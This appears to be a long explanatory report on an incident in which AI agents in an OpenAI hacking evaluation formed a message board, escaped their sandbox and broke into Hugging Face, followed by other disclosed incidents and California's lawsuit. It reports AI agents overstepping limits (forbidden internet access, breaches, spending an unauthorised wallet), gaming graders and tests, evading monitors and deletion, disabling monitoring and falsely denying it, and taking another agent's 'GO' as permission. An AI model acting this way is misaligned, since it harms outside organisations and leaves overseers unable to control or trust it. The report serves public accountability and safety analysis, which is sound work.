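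Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could check only part of it. Wijk and colleagues studied the traces and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Their brief did not cover the model's training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their findings are therefore strongest on what the agents did in July and why. For the training and the missed warnings, the public depends on OpenAI's own account, parts of which the security firm CrowdStrike checked at OpenAI's request.

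### Tasks with no way through

Each ExploitGym task gives the agent one weakness in a program, which it has to use to get the flag. Some of these weaknesses can't be used that way. For example, the agent that started the main message board had to attack a program whose faulty part produced output that the rest of the program never read, so controlling that output didn't help. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved using the given weakness. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had got it.

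These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more effort than its customers can use, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces as it works. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board.

A person in this position would probably report that the task was broken. The agents rarely gave up, and what they did next was against their instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail otherwise. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the August report leaves out the exact prompt. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it also told the agents to leave other companies' computers alone.

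Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate any task's flag from public information about the test. They had also read in the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. Most of their later work went into getting past this check, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked. Some agents also studied ways to alter the records of their actions to fool the scorer. But OpenAI had never switched the check on. An agent could have submitted a calculated flag on the first evening and passed, and OpenAI concedes that the effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

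This finding bears on how the attack could have been prevented. In the August report, OpenAI still describes agents that were looking for solutions online, which would suggest hiding the answers better. But in its summary of the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents involved already had the flag, so hiding the answers would have done little to stop them.

### How a reward for passing can teach cheating

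AI companies improve their agents largely by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. In a common version, the strength of the adjustment is the attempt's score minus the average score for that task.

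Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that is impossible to do properly because a necessary file is missing. In 99 of them it works honestly, fails and scores 0. In the other it searches a neighbouring computer, finds a finished answer and copies it. The grader checks only the answer and gives it 1. The average score is 0.01, so each honest attempt gets an adjustment of −0.01 and the dishonest one gets +0.99. If the task had worked, many honest attempts would also have scored 1, and cheating would have had no such advantage. Training therefore favours cheating most strongly on impossible tasks, where nothing else earns a reward.

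The adjustment also applies to every step of the successful attempt. The model becomes more likely to try another route when a tool fails, to test whether a password works elsewhere and to keep going after many failures. Engineers value all these habits, and OpenAI deliberately trained its unreleased model for persistence. After thousands of tasks, the model applies the habits to new problems, including ones where the other route goes through somebody else's computer. It can do this without any wish to harm the owner. The score contains no penalty for breaking in, so training does not discourage it.

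OpenAI found real cases of this when it went back through its training records. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a flaw in the testing tool, used it to reach the original and made an exact copy. It considered in its notes whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular update time, but the page it was using had no setting for that. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, changed the time that way and, like the first agent, received a reward.

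In one of the training runs that produced the unreleased model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. Constantin calls the rewards for this probing the most uncomfortable finding in the August report. They are also the hardest to blame on bad luck, since OpenAI wrote or chose both the tasks and the graders. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the behaviour in July. That caution is reasonable, because the model was also becoming more capable during training and might have found more openings anyway. A good test would be to train a second model without the broken tasks and compare the two, but nobody outside OpenAI has the access to do this. METR has asked for investigations in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause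 investigations*.

### How the agents influenced one another

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official tool that lets one agent pass jobs to others. It had switched this tool off for ExploitGym, and the agents improvised a replacement. The company thinks the habit carried over from training with the tool. Typically, an agent would save a file as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and infer that other agents were there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file from a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it.

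On the board that grew up in July, agents gave each other orders as well as help. One agent was about to run its own code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped after noting that its task covered only the test's target. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. It had treated another agent's message as permission, though no person had authorised anything.

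Other agents refused. One wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't," after reading on the board about the attack. So the models could recognise the problem and act on it, but few agents did. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

### What OpenAI had decided

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since the classifiers in its products would have flagged ExploitGym itself. But that reason doesn't apply to every safeguard it left out. An agent can attack the program it has permission to attack while following an instruction to leave everything else alone. After July, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and the harness that its products use. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell, in some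 cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands before they run, on records of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It has given no figures for how the added instructions affect scores on the solvable tasks. Still, the results suggest that it could have measured its models' attack skills while keeping much of the protection.

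The test environment had a design weakness as well as the flaws that nobody knew about. Thousands of agents used the same Artifactory service, at first with the same login, so they could communicate through it. The service also had its own internet connection, which gave them a way out of the environment. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it. But it could have supplied the packages from a store with no internet connection, so that a flaw in the store would not have let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment after the attack.

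Supervision would have been the easiest of the missing protections to add, because OpenAI already used automated monitors to read agents' notes in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work. It did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, doubts that such monitors are a good defence. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, who found that the AI analysis the investigators relied on was often wrong or missed key details. But Greenblatt needed AI to explain more than a thousand very long traces, which is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. An agent that writes "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its notes is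 not hard to catch. Greenblatt also worries that future models may not reason in readable language at all, which is a more serious problem for OpenAI's plans.

### The warnings from May to July

Agents did similar things on a smaller scale in the two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get Artifactory to fetch them and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded with a similar trick. That day, agents doing unrelated work also found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack seven weeks later, and it isn't clear whether anyone at the company knew about it in May.

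Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that staff decided more than once not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. For the events in May, this claim goes slightly beyond OpenAI's August report, which records what the team saw but no decision about it.

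On 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many possible entrances on a network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on such early signals.

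OpenAI has not explained the advice. The staff may have thought a port sweep was normal for an agent whose job was to hack something. If so, the test had made the alarm less useful, because an agent attacking its permitted target can look much like one attacking OpenAI's network. Staff would have had to read the agents' notes to tell the difference, and no monitor was doing that.

OpenAI's responders repaired the break-in they found on 5 July as an ordinary security problem. The leaders responsible did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although one group of colleagues had seen such activity in May and another in June. OpenAI says this happened because such behaviour fitted neither its safety categories nor its security ones. That is plausible for a new kind of event, but it also means that nobody had the job of putting the observations together.

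OpenAI had trained the unreleased model during the weeks when agents had both the message board and a route to the internet. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the old messages but did not undo that training. They resumed the tests with the same model on 7 July, and its agents built a new board by another method the next day.

In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, published the same month, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure to respond sooner rather than just the chance to do so. It also wrote in the summary that the incident "should never have occurred".

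Stopping the run on 27 June would not alone have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out came from runs that OpenAI started in July. A proper inquiry then might well have prevented it, because it would have shown that agents were cooperating across separate tests and reaching forbidden places. OpenAI would then have had good reason not to launch tens of thousands more of them on the same service.

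### Would one repair have been enough?

Many security specialists see the attack as a failure of ordinary precautions. Those Kahn describes would treat an agent like a potentially rogue employee, tightly limiting what it can reach and monitoring the network live. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the missed warnings and on gaps in monitoring and governance.

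Brockman appears to have told journalists in July that current models are good at so many things that it is hard to keep track of any one ability, though his remark, as reported in *OpenAI president suggests AI labs are struggling to control models* (Forlini, 2026), is slightly garbled. OpenAI later concluded that the attack was its own failure, of alignment as much as of security. California's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blame it on what the company knew and did.

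Better isolation could have protected Hugging Face without any change in the models. If none of the computers the agents could reach had been able to connect to the internet, the agents could have cheated, conspired and taken over Artifactory without affecting anyone outside OpenAI. But the isolation would have had to be much stronger, because OpenAI improved it on 5 and 6 July and the agents were out again by 8 July. It would also have had to stop the agents from changing its controls. On 19 July, agents that controlled part of OpenAI's cloud systems created new connection points that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. Researchers therefore warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

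A better-behaved model could also have prevented the attack, even if the environment still had security holes, because an agent that reports a broken task and stops doesn't need a way out. But if a model stays within its limits 999 times in 1,000, a batch of 20,000 agents will still contain about 20 that don't, and any of them may find a way out and tell the rest. Most of the others would ignore the message, so the damage would probably be far smaller, but a laboratory couldn't count on there being none. The problem also wasn't limited to one experimental model. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5 per cent of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, though the version on sale had its safeguards in place.

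Closer supervision might also have worked, if somebody had acted on what it revealed. The June alert gives reason to doubt that anyone would have, because staff received it, roughly understood what was happening and let the test continue. OpenAI needed a clear rule about who must stop a test after an alert, and it didn't have one.

Any of these changes, made thoroughly enough, would probably have prevented the harm to Hugging Face. The security specialists are therefore right that stronger isolation would have been enough, but wrong if they mean that weak isolation was the only fault. Brockman is right that models are becoming harder to control, which explains why the agents found flaws nobody knew about. But it doesn't explain why people who had seen the message board didn't tell those who restarted the tests.

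California's word describes the kind of event better than its details. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents cooperate without permission, reach the internet and use Artifactory to get at other systems, though nobody could have predicted that 700 agents would attack that particular company for clues about a check that didn't exist. OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had encountered or created each part of it before July. The test's creators had warned about the tasks, OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent, and its staff had seen agents messaging each other in May.

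This makes it hard to call the attack purely an "AI error". The agents broke their instructions, and some noted this as they did it, so they weren't just following a bad order. But they had learned their habits in OpenAI's training and acted on them under conditions that OpenAI chose. A similar argument followed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups on the message board as AI "civilizations". Critics objected that the word drew attention away from OpenAI. Kahn accepts their point about responsibility but defends the metaphor because it helps non-specialists. A reader can find the agents' cooperation remarkable and still hold OpenAI responsible for it.

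### Delangue's demand for the traces

Delangue met OpenAI executives soon after the disclosure, and on 25 July he made public his requests for the traces and for computing power. He wrote that the attack "deserves an unprecedented response," according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported at the time that OpenAI had not agreed to either request.

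Delangue has since called for a law requiring companies to publish traces of what the engineers asked for and what the agents did, so that outsiders can tell human error, system error and AI error apart. If the engineers had told the agents to pass by any means, the engineers would be mainly at fault. If a service gave administrator rights to anyone who sent it a forged request, as Artifactory did in June, the system was at fault. If the instructions were clear and an agent noted that it was breaking them, the model was at fault. The July attack involved at least system error and AI error, and human error is hard to rule out because the prompt is missing.

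Others in the field wanted much the same. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who asked for "far more details" and for more openness about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether its values had drifted as it passed work down to other agents. The August evidence largely answers his question. No single agent was in charge, many knew they were outside their task, and they persuaded one another to continue.

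OpenAI has released a good deal, but not the redacted traces that Delangue asked for. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two of its staff described the months before the attack. The August publications then added a detailed timeline and short extracts from the agents' notes. Delangue told Fortune that AI companies could simply read their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring", and that he had asked for the traces in redacted form (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). They would need redacting because they contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack. Wijk and colleagues worked from traces that OpenAI described as unredacted, though most seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI let them print only thirty passages of raw reasoning, citing its intellectual property.

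OpenAI did not publish the full traces or the prompt in August. It had also not disclosed an earlier case in which its agents took over a German wiki as a message board, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the limits on the outside investigators to an aircraft maker restricting the inquiry into a crash of its own plane.

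Even complete traces would answer only part of the question of blame. They record what the agents did and what OpenAI told them to do, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or what the leaders knew when they approved the restart in July. To find that out, an investigator would need the staff's messages and the power to question them.

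## Was it a single failure or one of many?

According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The July attack is one of those cases. By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had published fewer than 30 reports of misbehaving models, some of which describe nothing like a break-in. So OpenAI's agents had certainly exceeded their limits at other times, but it is much less clear how many of those cases resembled the July attack.

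### The cases OpenAI has published

OpenAI published its first six incident reports on 16 September under a new, voluntary disclosure scheme. In the mildest incident, a model had solved a problem by running code, but its instructions asked for a web source, so it uploaded a file to a public site and cited that. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates uploads of this sort to October 2025 and January 2026, months before the July attack.

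Other reports describe behavior more like the July incident. One describes agents using Artifactory as a message board during training. Agents told to work only with local files put a workbook on a public website so that other agents could fetch it. A model that needed earnings figures for a California county searched GitHub for leaked API keys, which programs use as passwords. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

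Two reports are about notes that models wrote to themselves. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. An unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family told itself in 27 such summaries to ignore its developers' messages and to "feel no obligation to be subservient" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about hiding mistakes, including one that said "Be transparent only if asked."

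By 16 October the public log had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI marked two of the four newest as "critical". In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. In the other, an agent looking up public data went on to change live systems. In a less serious case on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made a payment from it to finish a task. Before the payment, the model's reasoning had addressed whether this was allowed and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

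### Why the counts differ

The figure of 19 reflects what OpenAI chose to publish. Its log includes misalignment of any kind, in training, testing or ordinary use, and a single report can cover many events. For example, one report covers the Astra model's 27 summaries.

The usual figure for mid-November is 27 reports, which matches the 27 summaries only by coincidence. *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage from The Stochastic Parrot, attributes the figure to the news outlet NOTUS. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026), from the small San Francisco site Focal News, gives 28. OpenAI may have added a report that week, or one of the two news outlets may have counted the July attack. Either way, the log had grown by eight or nine reports in a month.

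OpenAI is also the source of the figure of more than 80, but California describes it as the number of times the company lost control of its agents "during testing". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", so the total includes it. Nobody has published a list of the 80. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give its investigators full details, so the state may know little about many of them. OpenAI's reply to the suit, as Smalley quotes it, does not mention the number.

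The two lists probably overlap without one containing the other, so subtracting 27 from 80 does not give the number of undisclosed cases. A model that invents a citation is misaligned and so belongs in OpenAI's log, but few people would say OpenAI had lost control of it. Focal News reports that OpenAI never disclosed the "vast majority" of the 80. If all 28 logged cases were among the 80, about a third would be public. If many of the 28 are minor cases that California didn't count, the public share is smaller.

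Timing probably explains some of the gap. Under OpenAI's scheme, staff publish a straightforward case within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations take longer, and they are the most likely to count as a loss of control. Altman gave a related reason in October, when he promised further disclosures. He said some cases involve security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected organisation time to fix them and often leaves the disclosure to that organisation (Constantin).

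OpenAI also had some freedom not to disclose incidents. California's new law on advanced AI did not require it to report even the July attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case can affect several organisations, so this figure is compatible with 80 cases. Some cases missing from the public log may therefore be well known to the people they affected. The unnamed victims in California's complaint include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools or colleges, international organisations and small businesses, according to Focal News.

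### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal was one of several government targets that summer. Constantin mentions more than one Australian government website and an attempt to break into a US Department of Education site.

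OpenAI's other June cases suggest that the delay may have come from late discovery. Of the four it published in mid-October, it had discovered three only in August or September. If it was also late to discover the Medicare breach, it did not know about it for most of those three months, and the main fault lay in its monitoring. OpenAI would then not have been withholding the news, but the Australian government would still have spent the winter unaware that anything needed checking.

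The hospital-bed case also happened in June, on a government's statistics website. OpenAI did not name the government, so this may be a separate event, but its report shows more fully how an agent comes to do such a thing. After the website refused its request, the agent found a way around the access controls. It questioned several times in its notes whether this was "ethical", but continued each time.

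OpenAI described the model as "highly persistent", and its explanation also points to the automatic grader, another AI model, which marked some of the answers right and others wrong without consistently flagging how the agent had got them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had suggested in September that graders with this weakness helped cause the July attack.

### The German wiki

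From mid-May, OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, with messages to one another. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), while Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need to break in. They used it to share tips on cheating at tasks, hacking and avoiding detection by human monitors.

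In June the wiki's moderators started deleting the pages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that an agent noticed they were deleting in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. This is one of the clearer examples of agents working against people trying to stop them. It happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

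A group of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and made the case public on 4 September. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but these are weak evidence because anyone could have chosen them. The traffic was better evidence, because some of it came from ChatGPT's service for fetching web pages and from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. The agents' activity also stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company.

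OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and called it misalignment. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's reason is weak, because the message board it had described in most detail was on its own servers, while this one was on somebody else's website. The company seems to have accepted this when it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Its first six reports followed eleven days later.

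### The monitoring cases

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The agents had been doing ordinary work and took routine instructions as permission to do this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of them then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were removing an obstacle to finishing the job, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

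The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading of permissions. An agent that made that error would have no obvious reason to hide what it did, though models also misreport their actions by accident.

These cases did far less visible harm than the Medicare breach or the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed them itself. They matter because OpenAI depends on its monitors to find the other cases. The most recent of the 19 published reports describes how, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automatic grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. If agents can interfere with the monitors, and graders sometimes cheat, OpenAI's count of incidents may be too low even when OpenAI wants it to be complete.

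### What other laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI publicly responded to the lawsuit by saying that California had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". There is good evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. By August, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had all disclosed cases of models trying to cheat on tests of their hacking skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarises these and OpenAI's own as cases in which models left their test environments and broke into other companies' networks through hacking and tricks such as impersonating people.

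The most direct comparison between laboratories comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute began on 25 July. It asked models from OpenAI and one other, unnamed laboratory to break into the same three simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them that certain systems were off limits, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause of what followed.

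The institute identified 19 events in which agents went too far. (These are not OpenAI's 19 published cases.) Seventeen involved the other laboratory's models, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, Sol used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, apparently without consequence. OpenAI (2026), which described the events on 4 August, did not say how many times the institute had run each model, so the counts do not establish that the other laboratory's models behaved worse.

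In the same statement, OpenAI described a case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The made-up name of the test's target happened to be a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. People were at fault here, and the model appears to have been trying to follow its instructions. Irregular reported related incidents in the same test environment with other laboratories' models. This supports OpenAI's point, but it is as much evidence of a problem with the environment as with the models.

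In a May 2026 assessment, METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In one, an OpenAI model crashed the server that was giving it a task and then tried to hack METR's own systems. In another, an Anthropic model combined several steps to escape from a restricted environment onto the open internet, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

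METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two further cases came from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic probably has more cases because it described more of them in enough detail for METR to use, not because its agents cause seven times as much trouble as OpenAI's. METR left out cases that were too vague, and a company that disclosed nothing would have none in the count.

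OpenAI's claim is therefore well supported with regard to the kind of behaviour, but "every major AI lab" goes somewhat further than the evidence, in which the named companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The claim is weaker on severity. OpenAI has described the July attack as its own most severe case, and none of the other laboratories' cases described here involved hundreds of agents working together for days inside another company's systems. The same weakness can cause a minor breach at one company and a major one at another, depending on how many agents are running and how well the company supervises them.

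### Many incidents, but no rate

OpenAI has had more than 80 such cases, so it can't easily present one of them as a freak event. Fried and Sabin drew that conclusion in September, when only six reports were public. But the cases could still share a single cause. Most of the published ones date from May and June, when OpenAI's agents could reach the internet through Artifactory and nobody was monitoring many of their runs. If those conditions explained every case, closing the route and turning on the monitors would end the problem, and "one failure with many effects" would be a fair description.

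Several cases don't fit. Models uploaded files without permission in October 2025 and January 2026, and agents interfered with monitoring a year later. The events at the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular happened in test environments that OpenAI didn't run. The cluster in May and June may also reflect where OpenAI looked, since it reviewed its records after July. In most of the cases, a model carried on by a forbidden route when the permitted one was closed.

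The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument about a separate case, in which OpenAI suspended internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. He praised the company for the pause and for describing it in detail. But he thought that a model that will get round its restrictions whenever that helps with the task has a basic fault, which better monitoring can limit but not fix. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected, and that it could also change some things internally.

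Working out how often OpenAI's agents misbehave requires the total number of runs as well as a complete list of cases. Eighty cases would be an alarming one in 125 if OpenAI ran the agents 10,000 times, but one in 125,000 if it ran them 10 million times. OpenAI has not published the total number of test runs behind California's figure.

The closest available figure to a rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents before the summer. AI News reports that the company used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of their runs, and that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting round restrictions or deceiving the user, affected less than 1 per cent of the traffic. The monitor found no scheming or sabotage in real use. That is reassuring about the worst behaviour, but 1 per cent of 10 million runs is 100,000, so there could still have been many minor cases.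 The findings are also a poor guide to what happened in July, because coding at work is a very different task from an impossible hacking test with the safeguards off.

In July only a small minority of the agents used the message board, but nearly all of those that had spent hours on it joined the attack. An agent's chance of misbehaving evidently depended heavily on its circumstances, which an average over all runs would not show.

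For the same reason, the growth of the public log from six reports to 27 or 28 in two months does not mean the agents were getting worse. OpenAI was searching old records and publishing cases it had found earlier. A later fall could mean better behaviour, fewer risky tests or monitors that missed more. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many runs of each kind OpenAI had done and how many of those anyone had checked.

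## What does California allege, and would a mistake be a defence?

In its suit of 16 November, California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance. A company can break that law without meaning to, so an honest mistake would be almost no defence to that claim. It would help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, which may depend on what the company knew before the attack, and it could reduce any fine.

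### From the inquiry to the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the July attack by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena's subject as incidents resulting from the company's operations and its models, which is wider than the July attack. Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

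The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling in the meantime. According to the California Attorney General, the company gave the state public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts are partly true, since OpenAI gave the state the most damaging number in the case, the 80-plus occasions when it lost control of its agents, but not the details of those incidents.

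Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit gives him more ways to gather evidence, because each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its witnesses under oath. The state might then learn why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

For now the state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they have reason to believe something but no first-hand proof. The defendants also include "Does 1–100", placeholders for people or companies that the state may name later. Altman is not a named defendant, though Smalley notes that Florida named him when it sued OpenAI in June over harm to consumers.

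At least one allegation is open to challenge. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the August report, OpenAI's staff made the connection first. Reuters' sources gave a version closer to the state's, but OpenAI was slow to find out in both versions.

### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

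California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice, whether or not it harms a competitor. The state can win by proving any one of the three, and a single act is enough. A judge would decide the claim, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury when the government sues them under this law for penalties and court orders.

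A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law, and the Unfair Competition Law then adds its own remedies. The only other statute cited on the complaint's title page is the one on public nuisance, and the main news reports don't name any others. A public nuisance is itself against the law, so the state could rely on that. It could also rely on California's anti-hacking statute, but that statute punishes people who "knowingly" get into a computer without permission, and OpenAI could answer that nobody at the company knew its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after they had been shut out.

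"Unfair" is harder to define, and California's appeal courts have never agreed on one test for conduct that harms the public. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of what the company did. Others require the state to tie the unfairness to a policy in an existing statute. A third group uses a federal test, under which conduct is unfair if it caused substantial injury that the victims could not reasonably have avoided and that outweighed any benefit.

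OpenAI has a reasonable argument under the weighing test, since a company that sells powerful models needs to know how well they can hack. But its later experiments weaken that argument. Attacks on outside systems became far rarer once OpenAI restored some of the protections its products have. If OpenAI could have learned much the same thing at far less risk, a judge may see little benefit in the way it ran the July tests.

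"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary fraud. The state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, not that anyone relied on it or lost money because of it.

The complaint challenges OpenAI's assurances about how it develops its models, including that it uses robust monitoring, test environments strong enough to contain the models, and appropriate safeguards throughout development. The state also accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". That wording is the state's, and much may depend on how closely it matches what OpenAI said. A general claim to take safety seriously is too vague to prove false, but a claim of constant oversight can be checked, and OpenAI has since conceded that its automated monitors were not running on the July evaluations. The state further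 alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

In a sharper passage later in the complaint, quoted by the Associated Press, Bonta contrasts OpenAI's promises with models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. He also cites OpenAI's recent admission that agents had disabled its monitoring, and research it published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI could reply that publishing such findings is the opposite of deception. That is a fair answer about its conduct in the autumn, but it doesn't address what the company told people before July.

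OpenAI might also argue that the constitution protects statements about safety research as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court limited that defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its overseas factories in press releases and letters. The court treated these as commercial speech, which the law may punish if it misleads, because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The parties settled before a trial could test the claims. An OpenAI web page about how it tests models may well be similar to Nike's statements.

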